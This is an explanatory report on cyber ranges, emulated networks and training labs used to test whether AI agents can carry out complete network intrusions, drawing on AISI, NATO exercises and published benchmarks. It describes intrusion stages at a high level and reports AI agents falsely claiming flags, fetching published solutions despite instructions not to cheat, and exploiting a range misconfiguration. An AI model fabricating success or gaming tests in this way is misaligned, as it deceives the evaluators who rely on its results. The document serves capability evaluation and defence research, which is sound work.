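# Cyber ranges and emulated networks for testing whether AI can carry out a complete intrusion

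## What is a cyber range, and what does it test?

A cyber range is a network of real or virtual computers on which people practise or test attack and defence without touching live systems. NIST's *Cyber Ranges*, a one-page description from the US standards agency, describes a range as a representation of one organisation's network, tools and applications that may connect to an imitation internet with its own web pages and email. Security staff have long trained on such networks. Governments, AI developers and university groups now also use them to test whether an AI model can carry out a complete intrusion without human help, from first examining the network to taking control of it.

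A host is one computer on a network. It may be a laptop, a server or a virtual machine, which is a complete computer imitated in software, with its own operating system, disk and network address. One powerful physical server can run enough virtual machines to imitate a small company's whole network. Companies usually divide their networks into segments separated by firewalls, which let only certain traffic through. A credential is anything that proves a user's identity to a computer, such as a password or a cryptographic key. Many organisations manage credentials with Active Directory, Microsoft's system for handling accounts and permissions across Windows computers. The server that runs it, the domain controller, holds the accounts of everyone in its domain. An attacker who controls this server in effect controls every Windows computer in the domain.

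An agent is an AI model connected to tools. It issues commands, reads the results and decides what to do next. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes the usual test arrangement in its *Incident Report* of August 2026. The agent receives a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data, and works on it alone over many steps. The security company NeuralTrust says that in the tests behind the report, the agent worked from a virtual machine running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that includes security-testing tools, until it solved the challenge or ran out of budget.

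### Emulation and simulation

There are two ways to copy a network: simulation and emulation. A simulation is an abstract model that runs no real operating system. It represents the network as a list of hosts, connections and weaknesses, and an attack is a move chosen from a menu. The program determines whether the move succeeds, either from its rules or at random. An emulation runs the real operating systems and software on virtual machines. IBM's *What is a cyber range?* notes that these machines mirror servers, firewalls, routers and personal computers, so people can use real security tools on them.

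Those tools need emulation because they interact with running programs. A network scanner, for example, sends messages to other programs and interprets the replies. A simulation has no such programs to reply, so the agent can only choose among the moves that the simulation's author wrote down.

An emulated network also contains any flaws in the real software it runs, including some that nobody knew about. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) report that agents run on *AgentCyberRange*, a set of test applications and networks from Fudan University, found working vulnerabilities outside the benchmark's own list, including a previously unknown flaw in the popular program ComfyUI. A simulation could not have produced that result, but it is faster because it has no computers to start up and no software to wait for.

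AISI calls its ranges simulated networks, but strictly speaking they are emulations. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a February 2025 talk, Mahmoud Ghanem of AISI explained that the institute was building them from virtual machines that can run off-the-shelf software.

### An intrusion on four hosts

Suppose a small firm has four computers. A web server in an outer network segment shows the firm's catalogue to the public. An employee's PC, a file server and a domain controller are in an inner segment behind a firewall. The agent starts on its own machine outside the firm's network and tries to take control of the domain controller.

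The agent can see only the web server from outside, so it starts by looking through the public pages and noting what software the server runs. It tries the login page without success, then finds a flaw in an old page the firm has forgotten about. The flaw lets it run commands on the server, which is called initial access. The account it has taken over can read very little, but a mistake in the server's configuration lets the agent gain administrator's rights (privilege escalation). It can then open a settings file that contains the credential the website uses to fetch documents from the file server.

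The firewall allows connections from the web server to the file server, so the agent sends its traffic through the web server and logs in with the credential it found. Security people call this lateral movement. The file server holds several thousand documents. One contains an administrator's password, which the agent tries on the domain controller, but the administrator has left the firm and the account is closed. The agent then tries many times to break into the employee's PC, which has every update installed, and fails. A routine handover note about backups, which the agent passed over the first time, names another account. That account still works and has rights over the domain controller.

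The task can be hard even if every step is easy, because the agent has to keep track of what it has learned. By the end, it needs to know how it reached the inner segment, which credentials it holds, which hosts accept them, which credentials have already failed, and that it never properly read a handover note. A long attempt produces far more text than a model can take in at once, so the software around the model has to shorten older results or file them away. If the resulting notes leave out that the administrator's account is closed, the agent will try the account again. The agent also has to judge for itself when to give up on the PC, since nothing on the network marks it as a dead end. The longer it takes to decide, the more of its fixed budget it uses up.

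There is some evidence that agents fail at this point. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 open-source hacking agents and two general coding agents on a common set of puzzles, and found that how an agent manages its memory was a key factor in its performance. On tasks that required combining several weaknesses, 83.3 per cent of attempts stalled because the agent either had not found all of the weaknesses or could not combine them. Most of those runs used DeepSeek-V3.2, a model well behind the best of late 2026, so the figure is a better guide to where agents get stuck than to how often they do now. *RangeFactory* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in whole networks. It defines a multi-hop range as one in which the attacker must use footholds from earlier compromises to reach targets in other segments, as in the example above. Across 1,148 such ranges,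 it found a substantial gap between early compromise and compromise sustained from hop to hop.

### From puzzles to ranges

Before they had ranges, evaluators relied mostly on capture-the-flag puzzles, a format from hacking competitions. The player connects to a server with a deliberate weakness, exploits it and retrieves a hidden string of text, the flag. These puzzles are now largely too easy for the strongest models. Frontier Model Forum's *the ai security landscape* notes that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in Cybench, a well-known collection. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that the same model solved 73 per cent of expert-level puzzles, none of which any model had been able to solve before April 2025.

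A perfect score on puzzles would not show that an AI can carry out a complete intrusion because, according to AISI, even expert puzzles test specific skills in isolation. Ghanem had argued the same in the 2025 talk. Most puzzles run only on Linux servers, whereas company networks are full of Windows machines and factories have their own specialised systems. Puzzles are limited in this way partly because a typical one is a handful of containers, which are lightweight packages of software that share a single Linux system. The containers sit on a flat network, where each can see all the others, so a quick scan reveals the whole network. An agent on such a network never has to work out what lies behind a firewall, or use something it learned on one host to get into another.

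Ghanem's next objection is that puzzles are made to be fun, so they leave out the tedious parts of an intrusion. Attacking a corporate network takes a lot of reconnaissance, much of it "incredibly boring" in his words, and competition organisers have good reason to cut it. False leads are rare for the same reason. He suspects that models and humans differ most on these tedious parts, and that testing them would therefore teach the most. Puzzles also seldom include the kind of monitoring that real defenders use, and he would probably want to check first whether an agent can avoid setting it off. Finally, puzzles reward players for finding a string, whereas an actual attacker wants an effect, such as stealing a company's data or changing what a piece of machinery does.

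Ghanem conceded that none of this is inherent in the format. A designer could add a monitor or decoy hosts to a puzzle, or move it to Windows, but AISI judged it better to build from scratch. He was just as critical of many existing ranges, especially those for training people, which are often built to demonstrate one vulnerability and leave the player little room to go wrong. Peng and colleagues distinguish five kinds of benchmark for hacking agents, including multi-host networks and single hosts attacked from start to finish. A test can have some of the features on Ghanem's list and lack others, so you can't tell much about it from whether it is called a cyber range.

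AISI's own later ranges show this. The Last Ones, a corporate network of about 20 hosts in four segments, has the size and layout he asked for, but AISI acknowledged in 2026 that it had no active defenders and did not penalize agents for actions that would trigger alerts. It has also proved hard to distinguish obtaining a string from causing an effect. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy, a hardened range with no planted route to the goal, in every completed run. The agent had to recover the stored, scrambled form of an administrator's password, which is also a string but, unlike a flag, gives its holder administrative control of the network's research domain.

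Puzzles still have some advantages. A computer can grade them instantly by comparing two strings. This also catches a common failure, in which an agent claims to have found a flag that isn't there. Of the 13 open-source agents that Peng and colleagues tested, 8 did this at least once, usually after mistaking similar-looking text for the flag. Public puzzles also come with a ready-made human baseline, because hundreds of people have tried them and the organisers recorded how long the first solution took. But those people also post their solutions online, so a model may have been trained on them.

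Puzzles are also cheap and quick to run. Peng's group produced more than 1,500 logged runs for a little over $2,500, or about two dollars each. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that a median successful run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with the cheaper of the two models. Part of the gap comes from differences in model prices. Even so, an evaluator with a few days' access to an unreleased model can run enough puzzles for a statistically solid result, but can make perhaps ten attempts at a range. Puzzles are also better for finding out which skill a model lacks, because a run on a large network may fail for any of a dozen reasons.

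### Starting outside or inside

In the four-host example the agent had to break in, but many ranges give it a foothold at the start. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart, includes this in its definition of a range, saying that the attack chains "begin at the point of initial network access" (CAISI, 2026). AISI describes The Last Ones as running from initial reconnaissance to full network takeover, but the agent does that reconnaissance from a position already on the network. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies "where access to a network has been gained".

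When an audience member asked about tricking employees into giving up their credentials, Ghanem explained why the agent starts with a foothold in the network. He said that attackers have many ways of getting in, and AISI wanted to know what a model could do afterwards. Earlier in the talk, he had said that deceptive emails were a real risk, but one documented well enough that his team could spend its time elsewhere. This is a sensible division of labour, but it means the range tests only part of an intrusion. If *p* is the chance that an agent gets into a network and *q* is the chance that it reaches the objective once inside, a complete intrusion succeeds with probability *p* × *q*, and the range measures only *q*. An agent that takes over seven networks in ten from the inside but can enter only one in ten would complete seven intrusions in a hundred. If an attacker already has a stolen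 password, *p* is close to one, so the chance of a complete intrusion is close to *q*.

Some tests cover both parts separately. Liu and colleagues give the agent only the address of a web application in one track and an entry point to an internal network in the other. The best system they tested, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 working through the company's Codex software, solved 16.1 per cent of the tasks in the first track and 31.7 per cent in the second. Multiplying those figures would not give the chance of a complete intrusion, because the first is a share of 110 vulnerabilities across 15 applications, and an attacker usually needs only one to get in. AISI instead uses two versions of a range called Doing Life. The agent starts inside the target network in one version and must first gain access in the other, which NeuralTrust describes as the harder.

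The starting point can also change by accident. On Zero Energy, the agent had a network connection but no credentials for the range's Windows domains, and it was meant to compromise the outward-facing hosts before it could reach the protected services behind them. Zorz reports that a misconfigured router let the models pass off their connections as internal and reach those services directly, including the domain controllers, so they began closer to the goal than AISI had intended.

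## What do military and national ranges offer for testing AI?

Armed forces built cyber ranges years before anyone wanted to test an AI intruder on them. In the late 2000s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the National Cyber Range because many senior leaders doubted that cyber weapons and defences would work and had no neutral place to test them. The designers modelled it on the Army's National Training Center at Fort Irwin, California, where units fight mock battles under close observation and review them afterwards. They planned for fewer than 1,000 machines and focused on measurement and repeatable experiments. Defense Daily reports that DARPA gave Lockheed Martin $10.8 million for the prototype's beta-testing phase. Pentagon organisations ran seven large experiments during that year of testing, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *National Cyber Range Completes Beta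 Phase*.

The Defense Department now runs a successor, the National Cyber Range Complex, from at least seven sites. Its networks vary from a handful of hosts to several thousand. Hosts can be virtual or physical, depending on how closely the customer needs to match the real system. A network can have red, blue and grey parts, representing the adversary, the friendly side and neutral parties. Military programmes use the complex to test new systems, rehearse missions and train staff. They can rent isolated machines and run the event themselves, or have the range's staff plan it, play the attackers and analyse what happened.

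US states and universities run smaller ranges, mostly for teaching. The Virginia Cyber Range, based at Virginia Tech, started in 2016 with $4 million from the state and served more than 200 high schools, colleges and universities by early 2019. Route Fifty's *How cyber ranges can help build trust in AI* (2026) describes a four-day defence exercise that the Ohio Cyber Range Institute hosted that summer for the National Guard, state agencies and companies. It also covers a panel on AI in ranges, where speakers mainly discussed possible future uses. They agreed that one of these, an AI instructor that corrects trainees as they work, was still a long way off.

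### Locked Shields

Locked Shields is the largest exercise on any such range. NATO's Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research and training centre in Tallinn, has organised it every year since 2010. Four nations took part in the first edition, according to SecurityWeek's *Locked Shields 2026* (2026). By 2026 there were 41, with more than 4,000 defenders in 16 teams. According to NATO CCDCOE's *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026), the defending blue teams spend two days protecting the fictitious country of Berylia against about 8,000 attacks by a red team on its power grids, 5G networks, and satellite and battle management systems. Blue teams must also handle legal questions, the press, digital forensics and decisions at national level.

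The power station would be the hardest part to find elsewhere. The SANS Institute, a security training company, built it from 69 physical industrial control assets and 99 virtual machines (SANS Institute, 2026). The physical assets include programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run machinery in a plant, and the screens on which operators watch it. The CCDCOE's own transmission system linked the teams' power stations, so if one team's generator failed, the shortage affected its neighbours (SANS Institute, 2026).

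### What an evaluator could use

Military ranges are already isolated, as any network must be if an AI agent is going to attack whatever it can reach. But isolation can make it harder to bring in the model. The strongest models run on their developers' servers, so either the range needs an outside connection or the model has to run inside it. In 2025, the organisers of Crossed Swords, another CCDCOE exercise, ran models inside the range. *Exercise Crossed Swords* (Dall and Hladky, 2025) lists openly available models on a self-hosted server with limited computing power. An evaluator who did the same could test only models whose weights were available to run there.

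Defence ranges also have good monitoring and logging. Crate, which the Swedish Defence Research Agency has used for tests and exercises since 2008, is a well-documented example. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues used Crate to study automated defenders. They placed the monitoring machines in a network segment that no agent could enter. The attacking program, Lore, wrote a log to Crate's administration layer, outside the network under attack, and the researchers later used the log to establish which hosts had been compromised. Evaluators need a record like this because hacking agents sometimes falsely report success, as several did in Peng's comparison.

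Physical control equipment lets evaluators score an attack's effect, as Ghanem wanted. At Locked Shields, teams can see a turbine slow down or a breaker open, so an evaluator could check whether an agent had cut the power.

The grey networks could also help test whether an agent leaves bystanders alone, which a range containing only the target can't do. In Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), Brigadier General Reid Novotny, chief AI officer at US Cyber Command, says that existing military rules cover hospitals and schools, and that the command has to "prove it out" by checking that a model does what it should. Placing a neutral hospital network beside the target would be one way to check this.

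Finally, the staff know how to restore a damaged network. On Crate they can restore every virtual machine from a snapshot, a saved state of the machine. Nyberg and colleagues then let the network settle for half an hour before each run. Physical controllers take more work to reset because they have no such snapshot. The SANS Institute's team restored every component of the power station to a verified state overnight. That is quick enough for a two-day exercise, but an evaluator who could reset only at night would get one attempt a day.

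### Exercises and repeated tests

An AI test needs many attempts because an agent's results vary from run to run. Suppose an agent takes over a network in 7 attempts out of 10. The standard error of a success rate *p* over *n* attempts is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or about 14 percentage points here. The usual 95 per cent margin is roughly twice that, so the true rate could be from about 42 to 98 per cent. Forty attempts would halve the margin. The calculation assumes that each attempt starts from the same state and does not affect the others.

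Locked Shields doesn't meet those conditions. Its 16 teams defend similar networks, but they differ in skill, and a power failure on one network can spread to the next, so the exercise doesn't count as 16 separate runs of the same test. People also learn and adapt during the two days. Smaller events have the same problems. In May 2026, Estonian soldiers attacked simulated power and rail networks in Tallinn while American soldiers defended them (State of Maryland, 2026). If an AI agent had taken the Estonians' place and failed, nobody could have said whether the agent was weak or the Americans were unusually good.

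The fixed schedule is a further obstacle. In 2026, Locked Shields teams had from 13 to 21 April to get to know their networks, and the exercise took place on 22 and 23 April (Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, 2026). A full rehearsal had taken place in March. An evaluator who gets a new model for a few days before its release can't wait until the next April, and can't repeat a test once the exercise is over.

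Much of the scoring also depends on human judgement. A program can check whether a server is still running, but a person has to assess a legal opinion or a press statement. The scores also rate the defence, so they are a poor measure of how far an intruder got. According to NATO CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025), scoring helps to measure and motivate the teams, while the ultimate goal is better defence across borders.

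Scenarios for training defenders also tend to give the attacker advantages that an intrusion test should make it gain for itself. In the Crate study, Lore started on a host that the defenders could neither see nor switch off, so they could never fully expel it. This keeps the defenders busy for the whole session, but an AI intruder given the same start would not have to break in or risk being thrown out.

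Secrecy limits what an evaluator can publish and what others can check. Janes reports that NATO has accredited Estonia's CR14, which hosted its Cyber Coalition exercise in late 2025, to handle material up to NATO Secret. Even the unclassified parts of a defence range may be restricted. Nyberg and colleagues released their logs and much of their code but could not share the network or Lore, which they acknowledge makes their study hard to replicate.

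The machines themselves cause none of these obstacles. The Crate study used a defence range between exercises and replaced the human attackers and most of the human defenders with software. It completed 134 two-hour runs from the same snapshot, which, with the half-hour pauses, amounts to about two weeks of continuous running on a single copy of the network. Rented commercial machines could shorten that time by running several copies side by side. AWS (2026) says its cloud hosted more than half of the virtual machines in Locked Shields 2026.

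### What defence ranges have published

There are few results, and the most detailed, from the Crate study, concern defenders rather than intruders. The study's agents were programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, rather than language models. The researchers trained them in a simulation and then had them defend an emulated network of 37 virtual machines. The agents could only switch a host off or cut it off from the other segments.

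Every host had ratings from 1 to 5 for confidentiality (*C*), integrity (*I*) and availability (*A*). At each step, the defender received a penalty of *C* + *I* for every host that Lore controlled, *A* for every host the defender had switched off, and half of *A* for every host it had only isolated. A defender that reacted to every alert could stop the attack and still score badly, because it would shut down the organisation it was protecting.

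| Defender | Average cost, attacker exploring widely | Average cost, attacker on a set route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,875 | 2,883 |
| Simple rule: act on every alert | 12,157 | 9,525 |
| Best trained agent | 8,597 | 5,812 |
| Human operators | 2,875 | 2,956 |

These averages come from runs with simulated staff working on the network. The human operators did far better than any program against the exploring attacker, mainly because they were good at ignoring false alarms. However, there were only five operators, and only two faced that attacker. Against the attacker on a set route, doing nothing scored best, slightly ahead of the humans. An exercise like the one in Tallinn would not have revealed this, because no team there is asked to do nothing.

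NATO exercises have also used language models, but the published accounts contain much less measurement. The 2025 experiment at Crossed Swords used models only for planning, and none carried out an attack. Participants drew up plans first without AI and then with it. Dall and Hladky report in their slides that the models produced in seconds what would have taken people hours, and that spotting errors and gaps took expertise.

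At the Locked Shields rehearsal in March 2026, a joint team from the CCDCOE and Swiss and Dutch defence bodies continued several years of experiments with AI. Pihelgas (2026), a member of the team, lists sorting alerts and ranking incidents among the tasks that defensive agents could do. In one experiment, several agents found the same vulnerability on different hosts at slightly different times, and Pihelgas thinks sharing what they knew would have sped up detection considerably. Pihelgas reports no success rates.

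Alias Robotics, which took part in the main exercise, claims in its own marketing (*Military-Grade Sovereign AI*, 2026) that its model took 15 to 30 minutes to solve forensic problems that take a senior analyst two to four hours, and helped to recover a compromised cloud environment in 14 minutes. People supervised the model throughout. The company does not say how many problems it tried or how often the model failed, so the figures can't be treated as test results.

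Crossed Swords, which trains people in attack as well as defence, came closer to testing offensive agents in November 2026. According to *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (Kovacs, 2026), the organisers brought AI agents into the offensive training, along with Daybreak, OpenAI's programme giving vetted defenders access to its security models. *NATO uses 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month for cyber defence* (Fox and Lion, 2026) reports that participants built, deployed and evaluated agents with an emphasis on human oversight. Neither report includes scores, and none of these accounts gives a rate at which an AI agent, working alone, completed an intrusion on a defence range.

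One civilian contest did publish a ranking. The New York Times' *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) describes a collegiate network-defense competition in which up to 32 Anthropic agents, with little help from the company's staff, competed as a team against ten student teams and finished seventh out of 11. Two of the attackers, who also used AI agents, targeted the Anthropic team while their colleagues attacked the students, so the ranked teams did not all face the same opponents.

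The US military has announced more plans for AI agents than it has reported results. The Army planned to start fielding and testing "two potential units" of agentic tools after a discussion exercise with technology companies, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026). By October, one of its task forces had "mapped out" a whole network protection team made up of agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). Cyber Command, which got its first dedicated AI funding in 2026, is piloting commercial models under varying degrees of human oversight, and Novotny told Axios that it would never release a tool with no human in the loop. Such pilots may show how well supervised agents work, but they would not show how far the same models could get on their own.

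## Can hacking-training labs serve as test networks?

Most researchers can't book a defence range, so they often test agents on targets built to train people. The trainees are usually penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their networks and report the weaknesses. Happe and Cito (2025) note in *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* that penetration testing certification exams use similar targets. Candidates get between eight hours and a week for a task such as becoming administrator of a domain.

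### Single machines, Pro Labs and GOAD

The simplest target is a single vulnerable machine. VulnHub offers such machines as free downloads that anyone with virtualisation software can run. Peng and colleagues explain that each one is a complete operating system, usually with several network services, and that the attacker has to progress from no access to full control. This tests reconnaissance, initial access and privilege escalation, but not lateral movement, because there is no second host to move to.

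Hack The Box, a training company, runs machines on its own servers for members to attack over the internet. According to Hack The Box's *Hacking Labs*, anyone can try one new challenge a week for free, while paying members get every machine, walkthroughs and isolated servers.

The company also sells access to whole networks, which it calls Pro Labs. Fischer, in *How to Play Pro Labs*, describes them as enclosed corporate networks whose machines differ in operating system, security settings and weaknesses. There are 26 of them, according to Hack The Box's *New Pro Labs arrive with a limited-time discount* (2025). A subscription costs $49 a month or $490 a year, according to Hack The Box. Even the easiest ones vary a lot in size. P.O.O. has two Windows machines and five flags, while Dante has 15 machines in several segments and 27 flags. In Dante, the player can reach the administrators' segment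 only by lateral movement.

An evaluator who wants to control the whole network can install GOAD (Game of Active Directory), a free, open-source lab from the security company Orange Cyberdefense. It has five Windows servers in three domains. Two of the domains form one forest, a group of domains that trust one another, and the third is in its own forest. Three of the servers are domain controllers, and the other two run websites and databases. Happe and Cito point out that scripts imitate active users, because some common attacks work only while somebody is using the network. GOAD mainly tests whether an attacker can steal and reuse credentials and move from one domain or forest to the next.

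In Help Net Security's *GOAD*, the lab's creator, a penetration tester who goes by Mayfly, says the company needed somewhere to test a newly disclosed Windows flaw and train new staff. In *Game Of Active Directory v2*, Mayfly, writing as Mayfly277, reports spending months on the second version, which added the extra domains and linked databases. The main lab has as many vulnerabilities as its creator could fit in, but *Game of Active Directory (GOAD)*, part of the documentation for Ludus, a tool that builds test networks, also describes a separate challenge edition with a flag on each machine, up-to-date software and Microsoft's antivirus program switched on.

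Anyone may run GOAD. Installation takes a few hours, according to Ludus. OWASP's *Vulnerable Web Applications Directory*, a list kept by a software-security non-profit, says GOAD needs a powerful computer and should not be put on the internet without isolation. The directory also lists smaller editions with two and three machines. Orange Cyberdefense's *GOAD (v3)* says the copies of Windows are 180-day trials, after which the user has to enter licences or rebuild the lab.

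Peng and colleagues class VulnHub and Hack The Box machines as single-host tests, a step up from competition puzzles. They class GOAD as a multi-host network and judge it closest to a real enterprise Active Directory in layout and variety of attacks. But they are comparing it with single hosts and containers, so their judgment doesn't show that GOAD is closer than a range like The Last Ones. They also caution that existing multi-host tests are too small and too static to support claims about large company networks.

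### What agents have done in them

Happe and Cito placed their agent on GOAD's network with a list of likely usernames but no passwords. One OpenAI model, o1, did the planning, and another, GPT-4o, chose and ran the commands. The agent took over user accounts without human help, in one case by obtaining and cracking a scrambled password, but it made only first attempts at lateral movement. Stronger systems soon followed. In *Proactive Security Virtual Summit*, the chief executive of Horizon3, which sells automated penetration testing, talks of being able to "solve GOAD in minutes". That is a sales claim, but if it is even roughly right, GOAD can no longer be used to tell the best systems apart.

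*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports the more detailed results on Pro Labs. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, the company that took part in Locked Shields. The paper is mainly about how agents fare against active defenders, but the researchers first ran agents in undefended labs. They chose the two easiest Pro Labs, gave each agent only a starting address and stopped it after about eight hours.

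The study's outline describes a comparison of five models, but the results cover only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and alias2-mini, a small model from Alias Robotics. The researchers tried three set-ups: one agent working alone, a lead agent starting others that worked separately, and a team whose agents could also message each other. A single Opus 4.5 agent found all five flags on P.O.O. in 77 minutes, but Dante was much harder.

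| Model | Set-up | Best result on Dante (27 flags) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| alias2-mini | Team | 1 | 7 h 45 min |
| Opus 4.5 | Separate agents | 6 | 8 h 27 min |
| Opus 4.5 | Single agent | 8 | 8 h 24 min |
| Opus 4.6 | Single agent | 14 | 8 h 3 min |
| Opus 4.6 | Separate agents | 14 | 8 h 3 min |
| Opus 4.6 | Team | 19, of which 14 verified | 8 h 16 min |

The choice of model clearly mattered more than the set-up, though these are best results, not averages. The single-agent figure for Opus 4.5 is the best of ten attempts, eight of which broke down with one flag or none because the connection dropped or a tool hung. Counting those eight as failures would measure technical faults rather than the model's ability, but excluding them would leave only two attempts. Newer models have overtaken both versions of Claude, so an agent today would probably get further.

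The scores also don't show how many machines the agents took over. One flag in these labs sits in robots.txt, a file that websites publish for search engines, so an agent can collect it without breaking into anything. According to a caption in the paper, the agent compromised every host in this phase, which is hard to reconcile with a score of 14 flags out of 27. The results list the cost of running the defending agents but not the attacking ones.

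*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "cyber range" much more loosely. Its ten ranges run in containers. Four come from VulnHub, four from the code-sharing site GitHub and two from Docker Hub, a library of ready-made containers. The tasks include guessing a blog's password and examining a computer for traces of an intruder. The paper describes the exercises as multi-host attacks but doesn't list lateral movement among the techniques for any of the ten. Under Peng's scheme, most would count as single machines or puzzles.

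CAIBench scores models on its ranges with pass₂₀₀@1. Pass@*k* usually means the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, so here only one attempt counts. The 200 is probably a limit on the agent's steps. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 60 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and alias1 each scored 50 per cent, and alias0 scored 30 per cent. Alias Robotics, where the researchers work, built both alias models, and the paper presents alias1 as a match for the leading models. There are only ten ranges, so GPT-5 led by just one. The standard error of a 50 per cent score over ten attempts is about 16 percentage points, so the results can't show which of the top three is best and are only weak evidence that alias0 is worse.

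### Cheap targets that somebody else controls

These labs save an evaluator a lot of money and work. A month of Pro Labs costs less than a third as much as the model use in a median successful run on Zero Energy. GOAD comes with a map of its machines and many of its weaknesses, so an evaluator can follow an agent's actions and see which openings it missed. Anyone who installs it can also save snapshots, collect logs from every server and run several copies at once. *PentestJudge* (2025), a study of how to judge the conduct of hacking agents, used a privately hosted copy of GOAD.

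Hack The Box machines, like competition puzzles, have human solve times that can serve as a baseline. The first solver's time is the most useful, since later solvers may have followed a walkthrough. GOAD has no comparable record because everyone runs a separate copy.

But an evaluator can't monitor or change the machines in a Pro Lab. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues could not collect system logs or install their own software, so they had to reconstruct each attack from the agent's side. They give this as a reason for moving to MHBench, an open-source platform they could control.

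The operator can also withdraw a lab. Researchers at Alias Robotics built an earlier evaluation on Hack The Box's Battlegrounds, a live contest in which players attacked and defended at the same time. Hack The Box has since closed Battlegrounds, so nobody can repeat those tests.

Anyone can keep a copy of GOAD, so it can't disappear in the same way, but its developers keep adding vulnerabilities. Happe and Cito found that the published maps of its attack routes were out of date, which made them useless as a fixed baseline. Two studies that used GOAD may therefore have been run on different networks. Evaluators can avoid this by recording the exact version and saving it. They need to take care when the Windows trial runs out, because rebuilding from the latest files could introduce new weaknesses.

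### Published solutions

As with the puzzles, a model may have learned published solutions to the labs in training. Peng and colleagues describe an extreme case from an older set of puzzles, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote out an entire session, including the computer's expected replies, without running any commands. This happened in 38.4 per cent of its attempts, and a solution leaked in 14.1 per cent.

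An agent with web access can also look up the answers, as the Opus 4.6 team did on Dante. The researchers found in the logs that its agents had fetched published solutions, and could verify only 14 of the team's 19 flags. A single agent had the same number, so the result did not show that teamwork helped. Some developers supply such material in advance. Peng and colleagues list two hacking agents, VulnBot and xOffense, whose reference libraries draw on Hacking Articles, a blog with many solutions to practice machines.

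GOAD's passwords are in the public files that build it. Players of the challenge edition are asked not to look at these files, but an evaluator can't rely on an agent to comply. Happe and Cito therefore searched their logs for moves that nothing earlier in the attempt could explain, such as logging in with a password the agent had never found, and found none. This check would catch a memorised password, but not an agent that remembered which account to attack first and then went through the proper steps.

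The published solutions also affected the test itself. GOAD takes its names from *Game of Thrones*, and its creator collects likely usernames from the Internet Movie Database in a published walkthrough. Happe and Cito gave their agent a similar list, to stand in for the research an attacker would do beforehand. A model that knows the series therefore has an advantage that it would not have on most company networks.

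### What private variants fix

Blocking the web is the easiest remedy. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues told their agents not to cheat, which reduced cheating, but they recommend enforcing the rule on the network. On a private copy of GOAD, the attacking machine needs no internet connection if the software driving it runs elsewhere. A hosted lab needs a connection to its operator, so the evaluator must allow that connection and block all others. None of this removes what a model learned in training.

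Changing the credentials stops an agent from using memorised passwords, but if a route depends on guessing a weak password, the replacement has to be just as weak. Otherwise the route disappears and the lab becomes harder than the original.

Evaluators can go further and rename every user, machine and domain. Software built on GOAD can already generate renamed copies with the same attack paths. If an attacker could get from account A to server B in the original, the same step works between their renamed counterparts. Evaluators could then run the same agent on both labs, and a lower success rate on the renamed one would suggest that familiar names had helped. Researchers on a project called CHECKMATE applied the same idea to single machines. According to Peng and colleagues, they disguised the names of 120 containers and left out Hack The Box because so many solutions to its machines are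 public.

Renaming the machines doesn't change the network's layout, which a model may also recognise. Peng and colleagues similarly note that a model can remember attack patterns whatever the machines are called. To prevent this, the evaluator has to remove some weaknesses, add others and check that the lab can still be solved. That makes it a new lab, so any record of how long people took on the old one no longer applies. Using only recently released machines keeps the human record, but this works only briefly because their solutions soon appear online too.

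An unpublished lab avoids the problem from the start. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also tested agents on two non-public exercises from CYBER RANGES, a training company that employs three of the co-authors. One represents a technology company with about 20 hosts. In the better of two sessions, a team of Opus 4.6 agents gained full control of 11 of the 13 hosts it discovered, in 4 hours 11 minutes. The other represents a healthcare provider and a government agency, with about 15 hosts between them. The agents gained control of both organisations' Active Directory systems after about 48 hours spread over several sessions. An operator sometimes had to tell a paused agent to continue, but gave no hints.

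The agents could not have found published solutions to these exercises, so memory of a walkthrough doesn't explain their success. But an unpublished lab can still have planted routes, because designers usually make sure trainees have a way through. In the technology company, the agents moved between systems using legitimate administration tools and passwords that were factory defaults or reused, without exploiting any software flaws.

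## How are multi-host ranges built or generated?

An evaluator who wants a network that no model has seen must either build one by hand or have a program generate it. Few people have the skills to build one by hand, and Ghanem suspects that good ranges are rare partly because those people are busy defending real networks. A generator can produce hundreds of networks from one description, but someone still has to show that an attacker can reach the goal in each one.

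### Building one by hand

The builder first chooses a threat and an objective. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes MHBench, a set of 40 test networks. The agent has to copy data files out of 10 of them and gain full control of particular hosts in the other 30. The objective affects the rest of the design, since a range for data theft needs a route out of the network and a range for sabotage needs machinery to damage. If the objective represents the threat poorly, agents will score well without doing what the evaluator was worried about.

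The next step is to draw the topology, the plan of which hosts can connect to which. The main choice is how much the agent should see from its starting point. Liu and colleagues restricted the connections in their eight ranges so that the agent would have to attack some hosts through others. They also wanted the ranges to include some services with no weaknesses, because an attacker on a real network can't immediately tell which hosts are exploitable. If a single scan in the first minutes of the log lists the final target, the network is not segmented correctly.

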